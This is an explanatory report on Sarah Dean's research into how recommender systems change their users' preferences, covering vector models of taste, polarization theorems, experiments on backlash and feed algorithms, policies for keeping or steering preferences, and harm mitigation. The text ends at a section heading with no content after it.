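# How recommender systems change their users' preferences: the work of Sarah Dean

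## How do Dean and Morgenstern model a person whom recommendations change?

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large stock of content each user will see. Social media feeds, video sites, music services and online shops all depend on them. Most of these systems learn from users' reactions. The system shows an item, records a rating or the time spent watching, and uses that record to choose the next item. Engineers have usually treated the user's tastes as fixed and built the system to discover and serve them.

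Sarah Dean, an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell University, studies systems for which that assumption fails. The research funder Schmidt Sciences, in its profile *Sarah Dean*, describes her field as data-driven control and decision-making, with applications from robotics to recommendation. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), Dean and Jamie Morgenstern, who was then at the University of Washington and Google, set out a small mathematical model of a person whose tastes change a little with every recommendation.

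### Tastes as vectors

The model represents a person's tastes and an item's attributes as lists of numbers, called vectors. Suppose the items are films and only two attributes matter, comedy and documentary. A person's preference vector, p, then holds two numbers for how much they like each attribute, and a film's item vector, q, holds two numbers for how much of each it has. The system predicts how much the person will like the film by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. This sum is the inner product, p·q, here called the affinity. A person with p = (0.6, 0.8) has an affinity of 0.6 for a pure comedy, q = (1, 0). Real systems use many more dimensions, and often nobody can say what each one means.

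Dean and Morgenstern scale every vector to length 1, so the squares of its entries sum to 1. Affinity then ranges from -1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions. The system observes this affinity as a rating, sometimes with random noise added.

Systems obtain these vectors in two main ways. If the items' attributes are known, a linear regression on a person's past ratings gives p. Otherwise, matrix factorization estimates both sets of vectors at once from many people's ratings of many items. Both methods treat the vectors as static, as Dean and Morgenstern point out, so an old rating counts as evidence about the same p as a new one.

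### One recommendation, one step

In the model, each recommendation changes p in two moves:

add η(p·q)q to p, then rescale the result to length one.

The step size η (eta) is a positive number that controls how far one recommendation shifts a person's preferences. It is a property of the person, so the system's designer cannot choose it.

For the person above, with p = (0.6, 0.8), the comedy q = (1, 0) and η = 0.5, the affinity is 0.6. The first move therefore adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the comedy entry and gives (0.9, 0.8). Dividing by this vector's length, about 1.20, gives roughly (0.75, 0.66). The affinity for comedy has risen from 0.6 to about 0.75, and the liking for documentaries has dropped from 0.8 to 0.66, although the person has not seen a documentary. The drop comes from the rescaling, which keeps the length fixed, so one taste can grow only if another shrinks.

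If the person instead dislikes comedy, with p = (-0.6, 0.8), the same film has an affinity of -0.6. The first move subtracts 0.3, and rescaling puts the person at about (-0.75, 0.66). The dislike has grown by the same amount as the liking did before. A person at (0, 1), who is indifferent to comedy, does not move.

Dean and Morgenstern assume biased assimilation, meaning that people's preferences move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. The affinity that the system records as a rating therefore also drives the change in those preferences.

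Dean and Morgenstern consider two kinds of step size. With a constant step size η, the thousandth recommendation has as much force as the first. A decreasing step size, η/(t + s), represents people growing less sensitive over time. Here t counts the recommendations so far and s is a fixed whole number. With η = 1 and s = 2, the step size is 0.5 for the first recommendation and 0.01 for the ninety-ninth, which would raise an affinity of 0.6 only to about 0.604.

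### The same content for everyone, and two poles

The rule comes from research on political opinion. Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019) used it in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* to describe a public whose members all receive the same campaign messages or advertisements. Each entry of a person's vector is a position on one topic, and the fixed length represents the limited amount of importance a person can spread over the topics. In one example, 500 simulated people with random views on three topics see the same advertisement five times. The advertisement ties a new product to one side of the first topic. Some people come to like the product and others turn against it, and the population also polarizes on the original three topics.

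Opinions in this model can polarize even without personalization or an advertiser who plans the messages. Hązła and colleagues let the messages point in random directions, sent every message to everyone, and proved that the angle between any two people's opinions will almost surely shrink to 0 or grow to 180 degrees. On average, a random message leaves this angle unchanged, but as long as the angle is strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, each message has a real chance of shifting it noticeably. A bounded quantity that doesn't change on average must eventually settle, and this one can settle only at 0 or 180 degrees. If the starting opinions are spread evenly, the population ends up in two opposed camps of about equal size.

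Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021), in *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, proved the same strong result for several variants of the model, including one in which people also influence each other. They also found that it fails when a coin toss decides each time which of two messages, at right angles to each other, to broadcast. Every broadcast enlarges the same entry of everybody's vector, so the state of the population depends only on how many more times one message has been broadcast than the other. This lead is usually large, and then people are near two poles, but it returns to zero again and again, and each time everyone is back at their original opinion. Gaitonde and colleagues call this weak polarization. Older models of opinion, in which people average the views of their neighbours, cannot produce even weak polarization, because averaging pulls everyone together.

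Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025) extended the result in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*. They removed the broadcaster and let randomly chosen people influence each other by the same rule. They proved that the population polarizes for any number of topics, unless it starts out in groups whose opinions are at right angles to each other. Their definition of polarization includes complete agreement, which a population reaches if its opinions start close together.

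In the original model, as *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange* (2024) notes, an opinion attracts exactly as strongly as its opposite repels, and these proofs do not change that feature. Alidou and colleagues leave open how large the two camps would be if attraction and repulsion differed in strength. This question matters because the evidence for repulsion is much weaker than the evidence for attraction.

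### Do people recoil from what they dislike?

The classic evidence is an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979. Guess and Coppock (2018) describe it in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* College students who supported or opposed the death penalty read a mixture of scientific evidence on whether it deters crime. Afterward, the supporters reported becoming more supportive, and the opponents more opposed.

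Guess and Coppock ran a new version of the 1979 study with its original materials, lightly updated. The original had given everyone mixed evidence, so they added other combinations: two reports in favour, two against, and pairs that included an inconclusive one. With 686 participants, by the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, they found that both supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved in the direction of the evidence. Seeing two favourable reports rather than two unfavourable ones raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale among supporters and by 0.23 among opponents, though the estimates for opponents could not be distinguished from zero. Belief that the penalty deters crime rose by about one point in both groups.

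Supporters responded in the opposite way to what the biased assimilation update rule predicts. Nearly all of the change in their views came from the unfavourable reports, each of which lowered support by about a third of a point, while the favourable reports had almost no effect. This may partly be a ceiling effect, since supporters started near the top of the scale.

Two further experiments by Guess and Coppock had similar results. In one, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Compared with people who saw one video from each side, opponents of an increase who saw two videos in favour became more supportive of it by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale, and proponents who saw two videos against it lowered their preferred wage by $1.70 an hour. The other was a national survey experiment on gun control with 2,122 people, run shortly after the Orlando shooting of June 2016. Most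 effects were close to zero, but evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction we would expect if the evidence persuaded people. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that such averages can't rule out backlash in some people, but they conclude that it is the exception.

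Coppock (2016) had reached a similar view in a dissertation based on 20 survey experiments. Its title, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, summarizes the effects of political information that he found. His later book *Persuasion in Parallel* returns to the minimum-wage experiment, alongside replications and reanalyses of other studies. "Parallel" means that people with different starting views shift in the same direction rather than toward opposite poles.

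The main result on the other side comes from an October 2017 experiment in which Bail and colleagues had 1,652 American Twitter users follow an automated account that reposted messages from the opposing political camp. The users' prior attitudes hardened, according to the summary in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news. Hązła and colleagues rely on this experiment to defend their rule, but concede that the rule does not fit other research in which contact with opposing views reduces polarization.

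This is less of a concern for Dean and Morgenstern's model than for the polarization theorems. In those theorems, a crowd that sees identical content splits because the content repels some of its members. A personalized system mostly shows people what they already like, so the attraction half of the rule matters more. The death penalty surveys also record opinions about policy, which can yield to an argument in a way that a distaste for slapstick probably does not.

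### Experiments on feeds

Experiments on recommendation itself come closer to the model. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users of X in the United States to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random. About 1,200 of the 4,965 people in the main sample had used the chronological feed before. Among them, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, and 11.7 percent of them followed a conservative account at the end, against 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change.

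The algorithm showed somewhat more conservative content, 17.1 percent of posts compared with 14.6. The share also rose for Democrats, but their views hardly changed. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and Independents. This looks like attraction without repulsion, although Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to compare the groups reliably.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. They suggest this is because people had started to follow accounts the algorithm had shown them, and kept following those accounts afterwards. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, past recommendations have a lasting effect only through p, whereas on X they can also have one through the list of accounts a person follows. A lasting change in what people see therefore need not mean a lasting change in what they like.

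A much shorter exposure had much smaller effects. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in all. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage, for 23 minutes on average, and chose each next video from four recommendations. Some participants were shown two recommendations that shared the slant of the last video, and others were shown three. Recommending three raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. Opinions barely changed, and the few detectable effects, all in a single study, were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

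The change in viewing does not by itself show that people's tastes changed. Someone who picked at random from the slanted menu would also choose about 12 percentage points more videos of the favoured slant, because more of them were on offer.

Longer exposure to deliberately chosen sources seems to have more effect. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, researchers encouraged young adults to follow particular video creators. Some participants could earn $20 on each of nine biweekly quizzes about the creators' non-political content. The researchers encouraged a placebo group to follow creators who rarely discussed politics. Participants with a quiz incentive to follow progressive-minded creators became more politically engaged and moved left on policy.

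All three projects measured opinions by survey, and the first two also tracked behaviour. None measured tastes as the model defines them. Doing so would require the same people to rate the same items before and after a series of recommendations.

### Other ways to be changed

Biased assimilation is one of several possible rules for how preferences change. Boredom is another, familiar from everyday experience, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users tire quickly of recommendations that are too alike. In their model, a user's affinity for a liked item can only rise each time the system shows it. Under boredom it would fall, which would dampen the feedback loop between system and user that biased assimilation reinforces.

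Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that modellers should start from effects that psychologists have documented. They turn three of these into update rules. In the notation used here, with γ (gamma) for the strength of an effect:

- Mere exposure adds γ(q - p) to p. People come to like what is familiar, whatever they thought of it at first. In one laboratory study, each additional viewing of a product shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the display drew attention to its unfamiliarity.
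- Operant conditioning compares an item with expectations, which are a weighted average of past ratings. A pleasant surprise moves p towards q and a disappointment moves it towards -q, by an amount that grows with the surprise.
- Hedonic adaptation adds γ(b - p), where b is a fixed baseline. The person drifts back to b regardless of what the system shows. In one study, reported happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening.

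The table shows the effect of applying each rule once, without noise, to the comedy lover and the comedy hater from the earlier example. The three psychological rules use γ = 0.1 and do not rescale p afterwards. The sizes of the changes depend on the constants, so only the directions are worth comparing.

| Rule | Affinity starts at 0.6 | Affinity starts at -0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased assimilation (η = 0.5) | 0.75 | -0.75 |
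| Mere exposure | 0.64 | -0.44 |
| Operant conditioning, person expects 0.8 | 0.57 | -0.64 |
| Operant conditioning, person expects -0.8 | 0.64 | -0.57 |
| Hedonic adaptation, baseline indifferent to comedy | 0.54 | -0.54 |

Mere exposure reverses the predictions for both the comedy hater and a mass audience. The comedy hater comes to like comedies more by seeing them. If two people see the same item, whatever it is, the gap between their vectors shrinks by the fraction γ, so a population shown identical content drifts together instead of splitting. This is closer to the parallel movement in Coppock's experiments, though those experiments gave people arguments, which mere exposure does not require.

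Under operant conditioning, a person can like an item and still move away from it because earlier items were better. When Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted rating, the user's interest rose and fell in cycles. The simulated user grew more enthusiastic until their expectations caught up, then a small disappointment set off a decline, and they lost interest in nearly everything until something else happened to please them. This resembles boredom, but Curmei and colleagues knew of no psychological study that had found such cycles, and they consider this a possible weakness of their formula.

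They also reject models with implausible end states, such as tastes that grow without limit or a user who almost always consumes one kind of content. Dean and Morgenstern's model avoids the first problem because p has a fixed length. The second objection still applies, since a person's tastes gradually come to match a liked item that the system keeps repeating.

Records from a working platform could help distinguish between these rules. Under biased assimilation, ratings of a repeated favourite should climb and then level off. Under operant conditioning, ratings should swing, and under mere exposure they should stay fairly steady even as the recommended content changes. Curmei and colleagues used only simulations and left the comparison with real users to later research.

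## Can a recommender please people without changing them?

Under biased assimilation, almost every recommendation changes the person who receives it. Whether this matters depends on the system's goal. Dean and Morgenstern compare two goals, each with its own reward per round:

- The affinity reward, p_t·q_t, is the person's affinity in round t for the item shown to them.
- The stationarity reward, p_t·p_0, measures how close those tastes are to p_0, the tastes the person started with. The goal behind it is stationary preferences.

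Both rewards are at most 1. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose recommendations, and its regret is the total amount by which its rewards fall short of 1 over all rounds. A policy whose regret levels off ends up doing about as well as possible, while one whose regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds keeps falling short.

Always showing an item identical to p_0 would maximize both rewards. But catalogues are finite, so most people's tastes won't exactly match any item.

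### Repeating one item

The earlier person, with p_0 = (0.6, 0.8), mildly likes comedy, q = (1, 0). If the system shows them only comedies and η = 0.5, each film multiplies the comedy entry by 1.5 before the rescaling. The ratio of documentary to comedy is therefore divided by 1.5 each time, falling from 1.33 to 0.89 to 0.59 and on towards zero.

| Comedies shown so far | Affinity for comedy | Closeness to original tastes |
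|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Total regret on the affinity reward levels off at about 0.92. The stationarity reward falls towards 0.6, so regret on that reward eventually grows by about 0.4 every round.

Dean and Morgenstern prove the same pattern for any item with a positive starting affinity. With a constant step size, their formula is

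(p_t·q)^(-2) - 1 = (1 + η)^(-2t) × ((p_0·q)^(-2) - 1),

where the left side is the square of the ratio just described. (Their Proposition 1 prints the exponent as -t, but the proof gives -2t.) Adding up the shortfalls gives a regret of at most (1 + η)²/(η² + 2η) × ((p_0·q)^(-2) - 1), which is 3.2 in the example. Here too the printed result, Proposition 3, differs from its proof: it has η² + 1 in the numerator. With a decreasing step size the regret also stays below a constant.

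The starting affinity hardly matters. With η = 0.5, a person's affinity for an item rises from 0.1 to 0.75 after six showings. Choosing the best match lowers the constant, but a mediocre match soon becomes a good one because the person's preferences shift toward the item.

The system does not even need prior information about what the person likes. On a conference poster, Dean and Morgenstern describe the simplest case, in which the catalogue contains an item and its exact opposite. The system shows one item for a short trial and adds up the noisy ratings. If the total is positive, it continues with that item forever; otherwise, it switches to the opposite. The trial lasts σ² log(T)/a² rounds, where T is the total number of rounds, σ is the size of the noise and a is a lower bound on the strength of the person's liking or dislike. With σ = 0.5 and a = 0.6, ten trial rounds are enough for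 a million recommendations. The expected regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

If the person dislikes the trial item, each showing deepens the dislike and so moves them towards the opposite item, which the system shows next. The system learns only which of the two items the person prefers, and showing that item then strengthens the preference.

### Mode collapse

Suppose a music service has 1,000 listeners and 20 songs, and keeps playing each listener the song closest to their tastes. Each listener's tastes converge on that song, so 1,000 different tastes become at most 20. Dean and Morgenstern call this local loss of variety "mode collapse". People with similar tastes lose the differences between them, but listeners whose tastes were far apart may remain so. The 20 groups can still be spread in all directions, unlike a polarized population, which splits into two camps.

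Personalized systems can still polarize people, depending on how they assign items. If a service ran the trial procedure above with the same two opposite items for everyone, its users would end up at two poles.

### Holding a person in place

Dean and Morgenstern prove in Proposition 5 that repeating even the closest item makes stationarity regret grow in proportion to time. The result needs an exception for items to which the person is indifferent. A system that showed only such items would leave the person's preferences unchanged and earn a perfect stationarity reward, but it would not please the person, so stationarity alone is not enough.

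Their remedy is to choose at random among several items placed around the person, so that the pushes cancel out. Take a person at p_0 = (1, 0) and two items, (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, -0.5), one 30 degrees to each side. Each round, the system tosses a coin to choose one. The first item pushes the person's second entry up, and the other pushes it down.

Writing the push as a matrix shows whether the person stays put. Multiplying p by the matrix qqᵀ gives (p·q)q, the push from one recommendation before the step size scales it. Averaging these matrices over the items, weighted by their probabilities, gives the matrix for the average push. An eigenvector of this matrix is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Here the eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 0.75, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue 0.25. In an average round, the person's first entry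 is multiplied by 1 + 0.75η and the second by only 1 + 0.25η. If chance has pushed the person sideways, the first entry outgrows the second and the person drifts back.

With two items 60 degrees to either side, the eigenvalues swap. The pushes still cancel for a person at exactly (1, 0), but any small deviation now grows. The person ends up near (0, 1) or (0, -1), liking one item with an affinity of 0.87 and disliking the other just as much. For two equally likely items, small deviations start to grow once the angle to either side passes 45 degrees.

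Dean and Morgenstern show that, in general, the person's tastes converge to the dominant eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue. If the system picks the probabilities so that this eigenvector is p_0, stationarity regret grows only logarithmically. This result assumes a decreasing step size. With a constant step size, the person's tastes never stop moving. At η = 0.5, a single recommendation in the 30-degree example moves tastes at (1, 0) by about 9 degrees. If the step size is small, the tastes stay nearby most of the time.

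### What the catalogue must contain, and what it costs

The method works only if p_0 can be built by adding up positive amounts of the catalogue's item vectors, after every disliked item is replaced by its opposite. The replacement is allowed because an item and its opposite have exactly the same effect on the person's preferences. This condition makes p_0 an eigenvector. For p_0 to be the dominant one, the items with most of the weight must also lie close to it, and the 60-degree pair fails this test. The logarithmic bound also requires that no two items in the mix are more than 90 degrees apart and that the person dislikes none of them at the start.

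A computer can check efficiently whether suitable probabilities exist, and can choose those that maximize the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, which speeds up convergence. The further condition is harder to include in the calculation, so Dean and Morgenstern suggest restricting the mix to items that fit the person well.

Two items are enough in two dimensions. In a model with 50 dimensions, a typical person would need a mix of 50 items, because fewer cannot combine to match their tastes exactly.

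Keeping people's preferences where they are also reduces how much they enjoy the recommendations. In the 30-degree example, the average affinity stays near 0.87, so affinity regret grows by about 0.13 per round. If the system instead repeated one of the two items, affinity would rise to 1 and the stationarity reward would fall to 0.87. The loss per round in this example is the same either way. Items closer to p_0 would reduce both losses.

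### How strong is the guarantee?

Dean and Morgenstern adapt their convergence theorem from one in *Streaming k-PCA* (Huang, Niles-Weed and Ward, 2021) about Oja's algorithm, a statistical method that finds the main direction in a stream of data by applying the same update to one data point after another. They treat the items as the data and the person's tastes as the algorithm's running estimate of that direction.

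A statistician who runs Oja's algorithm can choose the step sizes. *Streaming PCA* (2026) recommends C/t, where C must be at least about one divided by the gap between the eigenvalues for fast convergence. This is already inconvenient, since statisticians rarely know the gap beforehand. The designer of a recommender has a bigger problem, because the step size is a property of the user and the designer can't choose it.

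The theorem's requirements are also extreme. The decreasing step size is η/(t + s), and in the 30-degree example η must be at least 16. If the theorem's unspecified constant is 175, its stated upper limit, then s must be about 160 million for 1,000 rounds and 95 percent confidence. With these values, a person's first step size is about one ten-millionth, so a thousand recommendations of any kind would barely change their preferences.

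Even then, the bound on how far the person strays is larger than the greatest possible distance until billions of rounds have passed, which would take more than 270 years at one recommendation per second. Dean and Morgenstern point out that they could relax the requirements by accepting a more complicated formula, and they illustrate the convergence with 100 simulated runs. The theorem does not establish that the policy works for people who are much easier to influence, though it may well. Dean and Morgenstern also give no evidence that people's sensitivity falls as 1/t, a rate they relate to averaging over everything a person has consumed.

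### Finding out where the person started

The randomized policy requires the exact values of p_0 and the item vectors. In Proposition 10, Dean and Morgenstern show that if the recommendations cover every dimension, noiseless ratings identify p_0 locally, meaning that no other starting point very close to it would have produced the same ratings. The proposition does not rule out a more distant starting point that would have produced them.

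If the step size is known, the system can use each rating to calculate how far the person has just moved, and correct for that movement before interpreting the next rating. In the comedy example, the first rating of 0.6 implies that the rescaling divided the person's vector by 1.204. If the person then rates a pure documentary at 0.664, their original liking for documentaries must have been 0.664 × 1.204 = 0.8.

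The problem is hard in the realistic case, where ratings are noisy and the step size is unknown. Dean and Morgenstern left the design of an algorithm for noisy ratings to future work. Any such algorithm would have to change people's preferences to learn about them, and the policy would then have to bring those preferences back to p_0.

Learning first and controlling afterward may not even be the best plan. In *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025), Sattar, Choi, Dean and colleagues study systems in which one action both changes a hidden state and determines what the controller can measure. For ordinary linear systems, engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately without losing performance. They prove that this fails when measurements depend on the action. In one constructed case, the standard controller chooses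 the action that cancels out the measurement. Their model has no rescaling step, so the proof does not apply directly to preference vectors, but a recommender faces the same conflict between learning and control.

### The same method can steer people

The mathematics also allows targets other than p_0. Dean and Morgenstern present the randomized policy as a way to bring preferences to any direction that the catalogue is rich enough to support. Suppose the person at (1, 0) uses a system whose target is (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees away. The system chooses at random, with equal probability, between two items 30 degrees to either side of the target. The person likes both from the start, with affinities of 0.99 and 0.39, and over time their tastes drift to the target, although the catalogue contains no item there. The theorem requires the target to be within 45 degrees of the person's starting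 point, but a series of intermediate targets could take them further.

A company that knew enough to keep its users' preferences stable would therefore also know enough to change them. An outsider who saw only that the recommendations were varied and well liked could not tell which the company was doing.

### Which assumptions has later work relaxed?

Several later papers let the system start with less knowledge. In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022), the system offers a menu and the person picks one item, with probabilities that depend on their past choices in a way the system must learn. Each new choice changes the person's record by a fraction that shrinks as 1/t, much like the decreasing step size. The system has to keep the person's overall consumption varied. Its regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), measured against mixes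 of items that some choice of menus can produce whatever the person's history. No algorithm can always keep up with the best fixed mix of menus, which is a more ambitious standard, because some early decisions are irreversible.

*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023) describes the assumptions of Dean and Morgenstern, among others, as strong because they allow only one recommendation per round and only a linear update. Agarwal and Brown extend their own model to people whose recent choices count more than older ones.

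Dean's group instead estimates the unknown dynamics from ratings. *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Jedra and Dean, 2024) shows how to do this from a single sequence of recommendations and noisy ratings, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the sequence's length. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025) uses such estimates to choose recommendations. The system recommends at random for a while, estimates how past recommendations affect present ratings, and then commits to a sequence planned for long-term reward. Its regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lowers this to √T by dividing time into short blocks and revising the plan after each.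 Over a million rounds, this reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

These three papers assume that the influence of old recommendations fades, which biased assimilation does not imply. They also start the hidden state at zero, so there are no original tastes to preserve, and the two policies maximize reward. The papers make it easier to please a person whose dynamics are unknown, but they do not solve the stationarity problem. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, a tutorial Dean co-wrote (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026), still lists combined learning and control of such systems as an open problem.

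Work closer to the stationarity goal mostly changes the goal or the model of the person. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) allows preferences to move within a region of "safe" shifts, for instance those that would happen without the system's interference. In the paper's simulations, recommenders that stay within this region avoid manipulation and still generate engagement. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) combines Dean and Morgenstern's two concerns in one objective, which rewards engagement and penalizes large departures from where opinions would have gone without the system. The paper gives conditions under which the system is stable and shows that too much weight on engagement can destabilize it. *On personal recommendations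 in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) uses a different rule of influence and derives personal recommendations that bring opinions to a target even when the designer does not know exactly how sensitive each person is.

The randomized policy assumes a fixed catalogue. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) generalize the same update rule and let creators adapt their content to the users it reaches. They prove that, under mild conditions, if every creator has some chance of reaching every user, all users and creators end up in one cluster or two opposite ones. Adding a little random variety to everybody's recommendations, a common way to promote diversity, therefore leads to polarization in this model. Dean and Morgenstern's policy would not necessarily have this effect, because it draws only on items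 near the person.

In simulations with 100 users and 50 creators, Lin and colleagues measured polarization on a scale where 1 means that all creators are identical or exact opposites. The score was 1.00 when every creator could reach every user. It dropped to 0.35 when the system chose only among each user's five closest creators, but the restriction did this by producing something very like mode collapse, with almost no variety in what each user saw.

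## How does Dean's other work study feedback loops, and what do Reward Reports record?

A recommender can change what people do outside its catalogue. Someone who watches thrillers on a streaming service may develop a taste for violence and go looking for films the service does not carry. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) studies how a system should choose recommendations when they can have this effect. Dean worked on the paper with researchers at Cornell, Meta and Northeastern University.

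### Harm outside the catalogue

In each round of their model, the system shows a person one or more items. The person either clicks on one of them or ignores them all and chooses from everything available anywhere, including items the designers know to be harmful. The system never recommends a harmful item.

Each item's score is e raised to the power of the person's affinity for it. (The vectors need not have length one here.) If the recommended items have a total score of S, the person clicks with probability S/(S + c), where the constant c sets how readily people ignore recommendations. A person who ignores them picks any item with a probability proportional to its score. The system tries to maximize the probability of a click minus λ times the probability of harm, where λ (lambda) is the weight the designers give to harm.

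If tastes are fixed, the best policy is to show the highest-scoring items whatever the value of λ, because more clicks always mean less harm. Suppose harmful items account for 20 percent of the total score of everything available. If people click 70 percent of the time, they end up with a harmful item in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent of rounds. If they click 80 percent of the time, that falls to 4 percent. Adding a penalty for harm to such a system would therefore not change its recommendations.

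The penalty starts to matter once people's choices change their tastes. On average, each round in the model adds

α(q - p) + β(p_0 - p)

to p, where q is the item the person chose and p_0 stands for their inherent tastes. The first term works like mere exposure and the second like hedonic adaptation, with p_0 as the baseline. No item ever repels anyone, in contrast to biased assimilation. The harmful share of 20 percent is now no longer fixed, because it depends on p. A thriller might win the most clicks today and also make violent films more attractive when the person next chooses alone.

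Chee and colleagues judge each policy by its results at the point where a person's tastes settle, which can be far from p_0. They prove that repeatedly choosing the best recommendations for the current tastes, then calculating where those recommendations would lead, can produce an arbitrarily bad policy. Each round treats tastes as fixed and selects the highest-scoring items, so λ never affects the choice. Their own algorithm calculates how a small change in the probability of each recommendation would shift where tastes settle, then adjusts the probabilities to improve the objective. It may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

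They tested the algorithm on simulated users with tastes estimated from MovieLens, a film-rating site. For each of five genres, they took 100 users and the 100 films with the most ratings. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. The system recommended one film at a time, with λ = 100. The table compares the algorithm with the best policy for someone whose tastes never change.

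| Genre | Clicks, new algorithm | Clicks, fixed-taste policy | Harm, new algorithm | Harm, fixed-taste policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81.0% | 77.8% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Adventure | 67.6% | 64.5% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| Comedy | 71.7% | 64.5% | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| Fantasy | 64.9% | 60.3% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Science fiction | 81.2% | 74.9% | 3.7% | 5.4% |

The paper's largest improvement in the objective, 77 percent for science fiction, is relative to random recommendations. Relative to the fixed-taste policy, the science fiction improvement is 37 percent. In fantasy, the alternating procedure, which can fail badly in theory, got slightly more clicks (66.2 percent) than the new algorithm, with the same level of harm.

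These simulated users behave exactly as the algorithm assumes, so the results show how much could be gained if the model is right. Chee and colleagues note that we can't tell from existing ratings how people would have reacted to films they never saw. Their proof that tastes have a single resting point also covers fewer cases than it appears to. With the values in the experiment, the printed condition holds only if every affinity between a user's inherent tastes and a film is smaller than about 0.0004, which would make all the films almost equally attractive. They suggest rescaling the vectors to meet the condition, but this leaves those affinities unchanged. The simulated tastes did settle at the calculated point in every experiment, so the result probably holds more widely than the proof does.

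The algorithm gets its advantage by changing what people like. When Chee and colleagues raised β, so that tastes returned more strongly to p_0, the algorithm's lead over the other policies shrank. The objective has no term for how far people move from their inherent tastes. A designer who wanted to reduce harm while keeping preferences stationary would have to add one, and would probably have to accept more harm than under the current objective.

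### A common description for systems and users

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general form for models like these, called formal interaction models. It describes the AI system and each user as dynamical systems, each with an internal state, a rule for how inputs change that state, and a rule for how the state produces outputs. The AI system's outputs are the users' inputs, and vice versa. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, for example, the person's state is p, the input is an item and the output is a rating.

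They illustrate this with a model of boredom. A viewer's attention span halves each round and then grows by the quality of the video just watched. Watch time is the video's quality multiplied by the attention span. If quality is always 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then falls permanently to 0.5, watch time drops to 1 in the first round, then to 0.75 and 0.625, and approaches 0.5. A company that measured only the first reaction would conclude that it had lost half its watch time, but it would eventually lose three quarters.

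Dean and colleagues count a model as a formal interaction model only if the user's internal state changes. This excludes many studies of feedback loops, in which people's tastes stay fixed and only the system's estimates of them change.

They see four uses for such models:

- Specifying an interaction in enough detail to build it into a simulator, where engineers can test a system before releasing it.
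- Monitoring a working system by estimating the model's parameters from real data. A poor fit is informative too. One test of recommenders that assume fixed rewards found that the assumption was false.
- Anticipating what would happen under a different algorithm or with different users.
- Controlling the effects, through a better algorithm or through changes to the interface or public policy.

Dean and colleagues reviewed the research on content recommendation and found that most of it concerned anticipating and controlling. They partly blame the distance between the researchers who develop formal models and those who build simulators and recommenders. Their review discusses lines of work and does not count papers, so this finding is an expert judgement, but the work in this report is consistent with it. Dean and Morgenstern's policy and the harm-reducing algorithm are both methods of control,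 and they depend on quantities, such as η, α and β, that nobody has measured for the users of a real platform.

They also found that researchers tend to model viewers and creators separately. Dean has worked on both sides. Her work on creators includes a 2022 model in which they adapt their content to compete for recommendations. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) models both sides together, with the numbers of viewers and providers affecting each other. In this model, always making the best immediate match is guaranteed to be the best policy only if these effects are linear and the same for every group of providers.

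### When the audience changes but nobody's tastes do

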